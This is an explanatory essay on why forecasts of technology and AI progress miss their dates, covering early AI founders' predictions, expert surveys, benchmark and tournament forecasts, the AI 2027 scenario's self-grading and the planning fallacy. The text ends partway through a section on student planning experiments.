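# Why forecasts of AI's near-term potential run early: unfamiliar problems, unknown unknowns and slow adoption

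## What a technology forecast predicts, and the ways it can be wrong

A technology forecast is a claim about what a technology will be able to do, or how many people will use it, by some date. Air forces use forecasts to choose which aircraft to develop, investors to choose which companies to fund, and students to choose a profession. The dates are often too early. In a 2022 report, PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment, forecast that worldwide revenue from electric air taxis would be $1.5 billion in 2025. The actual figure was zero, according to the roboticist Rodney Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026).

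Forecasters have long predicted advances in artificial intelligence (AI) that did not arrive on time, but machines have also done some things years earlier than experts expected. Scoring these forecasts requires first establishing which event each one predicted, and the wording often leaves that unclear.

### Four events behind one date

In a made-up example, an analyst writes in 2010 that "AI will read household insurance claims by 2015". That sentence could refer to any of four events, each of which happens in a different year.

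| Event | Meaning | In the insurance example | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A system performs the task for the first time, under chosen conditions | A laboratory's program reads 500 typed claims for water damage and nearly always reaches the same payout as experienced staff | 2015 |
| Product | Outsiders can buy or use a version that works reliably in ordinary conditions | Insurers can buy a program that copes with handwriting, bad scans and missing pages | 2018 |
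| Adoption | A person or firm uses the technology regularly | Three insurers put their daily claims through the program | 2020 |
| Diffusion | Adoption spreads through an industry or population | Most insurers in the country use it for most household claims | 2025 |

The analyst's forecast gave exactly the right year for the demonstration but was ten years too early for widespread adoption. A claims handler who read it in 2010 and left the trade gave up many years of work.

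The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw similar lines in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate invention (new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots) from innovation (products that use those methods), and both from adoption and diffusion, and they argue that these stages happen on different timescales. People can also adopt a technology and still use it very little. The essay cites a study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Whether a forecast of "widespread use by 2024" was right therefore depends on whether use is measured in people or in hours.

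Marshall and Meckling (1962) complained about the same ambiguity in the phrase "technically feasible" in *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, written for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. If the phrase means only that a proposed weapon would break no law of physics, it doesn't help the Air Force decide whether to pay for one. If it means that the weapon could be built soon at a tolerable price, nobody can refute it until the speaker names the date and the price. They added that cost, performance and time trade off against each other, so a developer can nearly always meet one target by missing another. For example, the insurance laboratory could have had its "product" in 2015 by selling a program that read only typed claims.

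Forecasts can be inconsistent even when the questions are carefully worded. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 and told them to "think feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Automation may have looked harder to the second group because they thought about particular jobs first, or some of them may have read the question as one about adoption despite the instruction.

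Forecasters can avoid much of this trouble by dating each event separately. In January 2018 Brooks gave three dates for a robot that can find its way around an ordinary cluttered US home. He predicted a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. At the start of 2026 he reported that nobody had yet demonstrated a home robot that could handle both the clutter and even a single step.

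### Median, mean and interval

A forecast that gives a single year also doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. Suppose that on the day of its demonstration, the insurance laboratory thinks a product is equally likely to take 2, 3, 4, 6 or 20 years. The median, or middle value, is 4 years. The mean, which is the total divided by five, is 7 years because the 20-year outcome raises it without affecting the median. Development times tend to be skewed this way because a project can't take less than zero time but can overrun almost indefinitely.

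Surveys of experts show the same gap. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Answers could be no earlier than 2012 but as late as 5000, so a few very distant ones raised the mean by decades. Both figures exclude the seven people who ticked "never". A journalist could have reported either year as the one "experts expect". The survey averages over people and the insurance example averages over one forecaster's possible futures, but the arithmetic is the same.

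A forecaster can express doubt about a date with an 80% interval, which runs from the year by which they see a 10% chance of the event to the year by which they see a 90% chance. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median answers for those two years were 2022 and 2075, a span of 53 years. If a forecaster's intervals are well calibrated, about eight in ten of them will contain the true date. A wide interval may reflect an appropriate amount of doubt.

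The way a question is asked also affects the forecast. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how many years it would take to reach a given probability, and the other half how likely the milestone was within a given number of years. For the every-task milestone, the forecast reached 50% at 17 years with the first method and 34 years with the second. The researchers do not know which method is more accurate, and gave the two equal weight.

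### Bias and imprecision

Forecasts are biased when their errors lean to one side, and imprecise when their errors scatter widely. Forecasts can have either fault without the other. A forecaster whose dates are always exactly two years too early is biased but consistent. Another might miss by ten years every time, early as often as late, and have no bias despite being very imprecise. Overoptimism is a bias toward the favourable side, which for dates means too early.

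Averaging the errors alone can make an honest forecaster look overoptimistic. If the insurance laboratory announced its honest median of 4 years, forecasts of that sort would still be three years too early on average, because the mean outcome is 7 years. It helps to also count how many projects finish late, which should be about half if the medians are honest.

The weapons forecasts that Marshall and Meckling studied were both biased and imprecise. For ten systems, they compared an early estimate of when the system would enter service with the actual date. All ten were late, by 2 years on average and by 5 in the worst case. If each system had been as likely to arrive early as late, independently of the others, the chance of all ten being late would be roughly one in a thousand. The average system took 1.5 times as long as predicted. Multiplying every schedule by 1.5 would remove the bias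 but not the imprecision. The worst project took 2.5 times its original schedule, so it would still overrun the corrected one by two thirds. The best took 1.1 times its original schedule, so it would finish in less than three quarters of the corrected time.

Ten systems is a small sample. Military contracts of the period also carried little penalty for understating costs, so some of this optimism may have been salesmanship. Marshall and Meckling doubted that commercial projects would behave in quite the same way.

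A forecast that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year is wrong only if it happens sooner. Brooks predicted in 2018 that battery-electric cars would reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027, and people on Twitter called him a pessimist. The share for 2025, based on figures up to September, was under 8.5%. Brooks still counts the lateness against himself, and says he now looks like an extreme optimist.

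### Three causes of lateness

One reason forecast dates lean early is that forecasters underestimate how hard a known step will be. Suppose the insurance developers planned to turn their demonstration into a product within a year and allowed three months for handwriting, but it took fifteen. Marshall and Meckling describe a missile guidance system that was expected to weigh a few hundred pounds and ended up weighing a ton. Their cost figures suggest that estimates are further off for more novel systems. Technical experts sorted 22 systems by the size of the advance that each one attempted. Production costs rose to about 1.3 or 1.4 times the early estimate for small advances and to between 3.4 and 5 times for large ones, depending on which of two analysts adjusted the figures for inflation and the number of units. People misjudge ordinary tasks too. Psychologists call one form of this the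 planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take despite knowing that similar tasks ran late.

Omitted obstacles are steps that appear nowhere in the plan. The insurance developers learn in 2017 that the regulator demands a written reason for every refused claim. Their program cannot produce one, and fixing that takes another year. Epic, a US maker of hospital software, had a similar problem with its tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, trace the failure to one input, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which in effect gave the model the answer during testing. An unknown unknown is a factor that matters but has not occurred to the forecaster,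 so no schedule includes time for it.

Slow adoption begins once the tool works. The insurers wait for contracts on their old software to run out, retrain their staff, and argue about who is responsible for a wrong refusal. The economist Shane Greenstein, in Digitopoly's *Amara’s Law* (2026), lists the usual frictions, such as procurement rules, compatibility checks, training, and quiet resistance from people with settled routines. He also thinks designers misread what buyers want. VideaHealth, whose software finds cavities in dental X-rays, had to leave the laboratory to learn that dentists cared a great deal about its coloured overlays, which they could show to reluctant patients to persuade them to get a filling. Spreading from the first few users to most of an industry, which economists plot as a diffusion curve, can take far longer than the engineering did.

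### What evidence would tell the causes apart

The ten years in the insurance story can be divided neatly by cause, which is seldom possible with real projects. The developers had always planned one year of product work, which the analyst's sentence left out. Handwriting added a year, the regulator added another, and the insurers took the remaining seven.

Giving each of the four events its own date helps show why a forecast was wrong. If the product is late, forecasters misjudged the difficulty or left out an obstacle. If it arrives on time but few firms use it, slow adoption is the more likely cause. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, pair each stage with its own kind of measurement: benchmarks (standardised tests) for methods, uplift studies (which compare people's work with and without a tool) for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the last stage.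 High benchmark scores with weak uplift results suggest that the product is not ready. Strong uplift results with few regular users suggest that firms are slow to adopt it.

Separating misjudged difficulty from omitted obstacles requires the original plan, with its list of steps and the time allowed for each. Extra time on a listed step counts as misjudged difficulty, and time spent on an unlisted step counts as an omission. Marshall and Meckling wanted to separate mistakes in pricing the original design from the cost of later design changes, but could not do so with their records. They believed that the changes caused most of the error. Some changes came from technical trouble, and others came from customers who had revised their view of what the enemy could do.

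The causes also affect each other. Slow adoption can hold back the product because developers learn from its use. Self-driving cars needed time on real roads to collect the data that would improve them, and safety limited how quickly that driving could expand. Some obstacles fit under two causes. The regulator's demand for written reasons is an omission in the developers' plan, but it could equally be a friction that keeps insurers from buying. A workable rule is to count an obstacle under adoption if it delays the use of an already reliable product, and under the first two causes if it delays the reliable product itself.

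### Amara's law

People discussing technologies that arrive later than predicted often quote Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. Roy Amara was for many years the head of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California.

The origin of Amara's law is unclear. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates the remark to 1978. Matt Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, says that the occasion is unclear and that colleagues remember Amara making the point some time in the 1960s or 1970s. The idea was already circulating by 1965, when the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider, in *Libraries of the Future*, quoted as "a modern maxim" that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten.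 According to the quotation site WIST (2023), Bill Gates published a version in 1996 that compared two years with ten.

Greenstein offers an explanation for both halves. Technologists focus on the technology and neglect the economy around it, so at first they miss the frictions and later they miss how many small changes add up. His main example is digital music. The MP3 format solved the problem of shrinking a song, and the file-sharing service Napster showed that there was demand, but licences and payment systems did not exist. For some years digital music looked like little more than a costly dispute, but two decades later streaming had reorganised the industry.

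That account is plausible, but it is argued from cases that are mostly technologies that succeeded. Air taxis fit the first half of the law very well so far, but nobody knows whether they will ever fit the second half.

Amara's law is a saying, and nobody derived it from scored forecasts. Amara's wording gives no number of years, and the versions that do give numbers disagree. In MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, Brooks applied the law to AI. He judged that people had overestimated the field in the 1960s and again in the 1980s and were probably underestimating its long-term prospects, but he also asked how long the long term is. Without an answer, almost any history fits the law, because we can say that a disappointing technology is still in its short run and that a successful one has reached its long run. The law is also about effects, which depend on adoption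 and diffusion, so a laboratory demonstration that comes early or late has no bearing on it. A proper test would need dated forecasts of effects at stated horizons, including forecasts for technologies that came to nothing.

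## How AI forecasts have turned out, from 1957 to 2026

AI has a longer record of dated forecasts than most technologies, and it includes dates that were too early and dates that were too late. Several founders of the field expected machines with general human abilities within twenty or thirty years, and those dates passed long ago. In the past decade, many forecasters have predicted dates that were too late, especially for mathematics. One group's date for AI that could prove important new theorems was about forty years too late.

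### The founders' predictions

Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs with Allen Newell, said in a 1957 talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He and Newell published the forecast a year later. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so the forecast was thirty years too early.

Simon also made what may be the most quoted failed prediction in AI when he wrote in 1960 that machines would be able, "within twenty years", to do "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a US grant-maker, points out that Simon's next sentences are much more modest. Simon expected that people in 1980 would still do some jobs more economically than machines, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser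 therefore doubts that Simon was talking about human-level AI. The date was still wrong, because the machines of 1980 could not do most human jobs, whatever the cost.

Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". This had not happened when he died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote, more boldly, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which meant by 1997 if a generation is thirty years.

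In 1959 the British mathematician I.J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of roughly 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he predicted that machines would take over the hardest problems in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in 1994, give or take ten years. The 1962 and 1970 forecasts are for nearly the same event, so his estimate moved back sixteen years between them.

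One of the most famous forecasts of the period may have been invented. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine attributed to Minsky a prediction that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The journalist also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot could explore the Moon alone for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

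Other forecasters were more careful. In 1960, Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would do little thinking of military value before 1980. He expected people and computers to work best as partners for about 15 years, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". The earliest expert survey Muehlhauser found, from 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists. About 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The 27% were clearly too early, but the 42%, who expected them after 2022, have not been proved wrong.

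Muehlhauser concludes that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, that some but not all early researchers shared it, and that later writers often exaggerate it.

Disappointment had set in by the end of that period. In 1966 a US government committee found that no computer had produced a usable translation of general scientific text, and that none was about to. The government cancelled its funding for machine translation. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British body that funded it and judged that the field had not achieved the impact its researchers had promised. The British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

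Historians disagree about how bad the slump was. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, considers 1975 to 1985 boom years because the promise of practical applications kept money coming in. But after about 1973, few researchers still discussed human-level AI as a prospect for the next couple of decades. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, which applied specialist knowledge to one narrow task. By 1986, one that helped configure orders for new computers was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year.

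The caution was still evident in 2006, when the organisers of a conference marking fifty years of AI research polled the audience on when machines would match human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 41% answered "more than 50 years" and 41% answered "never".

### Ninety-five dated predictions

Measuring how common an error was takes more than a handful of quotations. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, which two other researchers had assembled by searching online. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong and colleagues reduced each of these to a single year and looked for patterns.

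The predicted dates for human-level AI had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 26 years, even excluding those beyond 2100. Later predictions agreed with one another no better than earlier ones, and experts' predictions did not differ visibly from those of non-experts. If the spread is roughly bell-shaped, about seven in ten of the dates will be wrong by more than a decade even if human-level AI arrives in the middle of the range.

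The one strong pattern was that more than a third of the forecasters predicted AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after they were writing, whether they wrote in the 1960s or the 2000s. Someone who always answers "twenty years" will be too early until the event really is twenty years away. This habit alone could produce half a century of early dates, without anyone making a particular mistake about the technology.

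The database is probably less varied than its size suggests. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of a collection of individual AI forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and the people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

Armstrong and colleagues also examined some famous forecasts individually. Four leading researchers, including Minsky, proposed the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave AI its name. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as using language and forming concepts. This was far too optimistic, but Armstrong and colleagues find the plan careful and the four researchers as well qualified as anyone alive, and think a sensible reader in 1955 would have trusted it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, made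 a much more accurate forecast in 1965. He predicted that the enthusiasm of the time would fade, because AI projects kept going through the same sequence of early success, grand claims and unexpected difficulty.

People remember Dreyfus because he was right, and nobody has counted the philosophers who were wrong, so this pair doesn't show that outsiders forecast better than experts.

### What researchers expected in 2016 and 2022

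Surveys that ask about specific milestones give a fairer test. Katja Grace, whose 2023 survey produced the conflicting dates for "tasks" and "occupations", also surveyed 352 AI researchers in 2016. She asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Alexander graded the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly* and was impressed. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later, about what unbiased forecasts should produce. Only one result fell outside the respondents' 90% intervals. They had been nearly sure that AI would by then beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, and it had not. They had also correctly forecast 2023 as the year AI would be able to write a good high-school history essay.

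Grace repeated the questions in summer 2022, mostly with different researchers, and this time the forecasts were badly wrong. By the time Alexander graded the forecasts, AI had reached nine milestones. All nine came earlier than the median forecast, and eight were outside the 90% intervals.

Some of that lopsidedness comes from grading the forecasts so soon. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so in 2023 a milestone could count as early but not yet as late. The timing explains the size of the errors less well. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that respondents had placed between four and ten years away. Respondents also gave future dates to things that had already happened. They did not expect a machine to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, but the program Pluribus had reached that standard in 2019.

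Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, regardless of when they are asked. The median milestone date moved back by three years between the two surveys, which were six years apart. If he is right, the good results of 2016 were partly luck, because "about six years" happened to be correct that time.

The survey's hardest mathematical milestone was proving new theorems of the kind that top journals publish. The median date was 2066 in the first survey and 2037 in the second. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) lists the distribution of the 2016 answers to this question, which came from only 16 people. Half of them thought it would take at least 50 years for the chance of reaching the milestone to hit 50%. The most optimistic answer was 10 years, or 2026.

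That person was right. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of papers on open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems. The model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. At least three of the results are of the highest theoretical interest. The same month, the testing project First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems and 24 hours each, with no human help. Thirty experts graded the anonymised answers and found that the best system had solved nine.

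There is still plenty of mathematics that AI can't do. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get those 372 results. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 open problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem, and the best model scored 3%. But the milestone was about theorems good enough for top journals, and both median dates for it were far too late.

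### Benchmark forecasts

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to grade than forecasts of milestones because they give a number and a deadline. In 2021 the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected 12.7% by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, close to what they had predicted for 2025. Nearly all of the jump came from one system, Google's Minerva.

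The same forecasters were slightly too optimistic about how well AI would recognise images deliberately altered to fool it. They expected the best system to reach 70.4% accuracy, and it reached 66.6%.

After that surprise, Steinhardt published his own forecasts. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that the top score on MATH reached 69.6% by June 2023, slightly below his median forecast. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters again predicted scores that were much too low on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. So at least some people can correct for having underestimated progress, though Steinhardt stresses that his success rests on only two forecasts.

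A larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants included subject experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. Their questions included when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts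 24.6%.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about two climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost far less in 2024 than it did, with median forecasts of $4.50 a kilogram for superforecasters and $3.50 for experts, against an actual $7.50. They also expected machines that pull carbon dioxide out of the air to capture at least thirty times as much as they did. They may have underestimated AI benchmark results but overestimated these technologies because a benchmark record needs one successful demonstration, while cheap hydrogen needs companies to finance, build and run plants. Two climate questions are weak evidence for that explanation, however.

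Individual participants, over all 38 questions with known answers, did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

FrontierMath shows how quickly AI can beat a hard test. The research group Epoch AI created it with more than sixty mathematicians in 2024, because few existing benchmarks were still difficult for models. Leading models then scored under 2%. The Fields medallist Terence Tao, who saw some of the research-level questions, thought AI might not solve the hardest for several years. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of fifty harder problems, each condensing weeks of a mathematician's research into a question with a checkable answer. The best score was then about 5%, and Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

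GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, fourteen months later. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！* (2026) that it also solved the last remaining problem that no earlier model had solved. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who set that problem, said that earlier AI systems had looked for numerical shortcuts but that this solution was close to his own.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June 2026 revision corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. The revision explains very little of the rise. At launch, all models together had solved three problems. Even if no model could have scored on the 19 faulty problems, three is less than 10% of the other 31.

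### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming at the leading company and then advances to superintelligence, far beyond human ability, during 2027. *AI 2027* includes numerical predictions for developments along the way, whereas most such forecasts give only a year. The group has since graded itself against those predictions.

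*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) put progress at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, was much too optimistic. It was 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. The forecast for OpenAI's revenue was slightly too low, at $18 billion a year against an actual figure of about $20 billion. The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the authors distrust that method because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power.

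In the newest grading, from August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that reality is moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. The clear rise from February's figure doesn't show that progress sped up, because they had meanwhile dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions that had gone badly.

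The authors think the scenario's account of early 2026, under the heading "Coding Automation", has held up well, but that its account of mid-2026 has not. China has not merged its AI projects into a single national effort, and leading US companies are less secure than the authors expected. Their worst numerical miss was on how much the public would care about AI, though they now wonder whether they chose a poor survey question to measure it.

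These forecasters graded their own work and chose the measures, so they could have been generous to themselves. Still, they name their misses, and a reader can check most of the numbers. They also pushed their dates back during 2025 and have since brought them forward. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term refers to the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software.

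### The record in one table

In the last column, "too fast" means that the forecaster expected progress sooner than it came, and "too slow" means the reverse.

| Prediction | Made | Date given | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer is world chess champion (Simon and Newell) | 1957 | 1967 | 1997 | Too fast by 30 years |
| Machines can do any human work (Simon) | 1960 | 1980 | Not by 1980 | Too fast |
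| Machines take over the hardest science (Good) | 1962 | 1978 | Not by 1978 | Too fast |
| AI "substantially solved" (Minsky) | 1967 | About 1997 | Not by 1997 | Too fast |
| AI proves theorems fit for top journals (survey median) | 2016 | 2066 | By 2026 | Too slow by about 40 years |
| Same milestone (survey median) | 2022 | 2037 | By 2026 | Too slow by about 11 years |
| 12.7% on MATH (Hypermind) | 2021 | June 2022 | 50.3% | Too slow |
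| Olympiad gold: 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | 2022 | 2025 | July 2025 | Too slow |
| Some Tier 4 problems may resist AI for decades (Epoch AI) | 2025 | Decades | All solved by September 2026 | Too slow |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | Mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| OpenAI revenue of $18 billion a year (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | End of 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |

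Apart from chess, the early forecasts in the table are about machines with broad abilities. Most of the recent ones are about AI first succeeding at a defined task, which takes only a demonstration. During the same years, other forecasters expected driverless cars and the replacement of radiologists by AI too early. Success in those cases depends on a reliable product and on people adopting it.

### Which predictions people remember

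A list like this is not a random sample, because people often quote the worst predictions. A spectacular failure makes a better story than a sensible range. People quote Simon's 1960 sentence without the paragraph around it, and hardly anyone mentions the 42% who in 1972 expected to wait more than fifty years. Forecasts that proved too pessimistic are now quoted in the same way. QbitAI notes with some glee that people keep bringing up Epoch's remark about decades.

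The best protection against being misled by famous quotations is a complete record that includes the dull forecasts. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. That is a respectable score, and much better than the quotations suggest. But we can't tell from it whether the forecasts lean early or late, because a forecast that something will happen within a year can fail only by being too early. If the event happens in the first month, the forecast still counts as a full success.

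Complete records also leave things out. The persuasion tournament had 172 questions, but the results so far cover only the 38 with near-term answers. Benchmarks are also biased towards tasks on which a computer can mark the answers, because researchers mostly build them for such tasks. Developers can use automatic marking to train models too, which probably helps explain why AI's results in mathematics in particular surprised forecasters so badly. That surprise is poor evidence about how soon robots will be able to fold laundry, and even poorer evidence about how soon hospitals will buy them.

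### Dates that are still open

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, remain unresolved in December 2026, but the predicted dates have moved closer. In Grace's surveys, the date given a 50% chance for the every-task milestone moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

Leaders of the main laboratories expect it much sooner. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, or by late 2028 to late 2029, according to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026). He has suggested an unusually demanding test of whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. His co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance that what he calls "Minimal AGI" will exist before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal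 AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

In the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) leaves that prediction undecided, but finds that AI revenue is $60 billion a year on the most generous estimate, well below the $100 billion or so he sketched.

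These people have all given dates closer than the old habitual "twenty years", so they will soon be able to see whether they were right, provided everyone can agree on what counts as AGI. Legg's forecast will be the hardest to judge. He thought minimal AGI would probably arrive before 2028 but gave a 35% chance that it wouldn't, so a single miss would be weak evidence that he is a bad forecaster.

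## The planning fallacy and other explanations of late projects

The founders of AI gave dates that were too early, as students do for essays and governments do for railways. Psychologists and economists have studied ordinary late projects for decades but still disagree about the cause.

### The inside view and the outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in the late 1970s. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a version of their 1979 article written for the US Defense Department, they observed that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take, even after missing many earlier schedules. Wishful thinking explains some of this, but they noted that people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it.

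They blamed the way people build a forecast. People who take the inside view work through the steps of the particular project, while those who take the outside view look at how long similar projects took. The inside view tends to give early dates because a plan usually describes everything going right. A building opens on time only if there are no strikes, late deliveries or unusual storms. Suppose twenty such problems each have an independent 5% chance of delaying it. Each is unlikely enough to leave out of the plan, but there is a 64% chance that at least one will happen. Planners who add some slack usually add too little, because they stay too close to their original figure.

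The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter jokingly proposed Hofstadter's law in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Under the law, a task always takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for the law itself. His example was computer chess, where people had kept predicting that a program would become world champion in about ten years.

Kahneman had run into the problem in the 1970s, when he led a team writing a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year they had an outline and a couple of chapters. He asked everyone to write down privately how long the full draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, what had happened to similar teams. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He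 also rated Kahneman's team as slightly below average. Fox's own estimate had been in line with everyone else's, and he had not thought to use what he knew about the other teams.

The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and the textbook was never used in schools. Kahneman says in *Daniel Kahneman: Beware the "inside view"* that the close match with Fox's figures was surely a fluke. He thinks the team went wrong partly by extrapolating from its first chapters, which were the easy ones, but mainly by leaving no time for events nobody could have listed in advance, such as divorces, illnesses and trouble with government offices.

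### Experiments with students

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested the idea on people with real deadlines. They telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were finishing their final-year theses. Each student predicted three submission dates: their best estimate, the date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and the date if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when the theses came in.

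| Forecast | Average prediction | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The theses actually took 55.5 days on average. That figure leaves out four students who had not submitted two semesters later, so the real delay was longer.

The students who predicted a later date tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77. The worst-case forecasts removed most of the bias, but they still missed the true date by 23.2 days on average, against 22.6 for the best estimates, because some were much too late.

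The students probably weren't just trying to sound diligent. In another experiment, Buehler and his colleagues asked 104 students to predict when they would finish schoolwork and chores that they meant to do within a week, and warned some of them that the researchers would check their accuracy. The warning made no difference. On average the students were 74% sure of finishing their schoolwork by the predicted time, but only 37% of them did.

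The researchers also recorded 78 students thinking aloud as they made a prediction. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for getting the work done, 3% were about what might go wrong, and only 1% were about past problems. When asked about earlier lateness, the students blamed temporary and unusual causes more for their own than for a friend's.

The next experiment was designed to make people use their past experience when predicting. 123 students had a computer tutorial to complete within one or two weeks. A control group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar work. A third group also worked out what finishing date this implied for the tutorial and described a plausible way they might finish then.

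| Group | Predicted | Actual | Finished on time | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Applied the past to this task | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 60% | 1.9 days |

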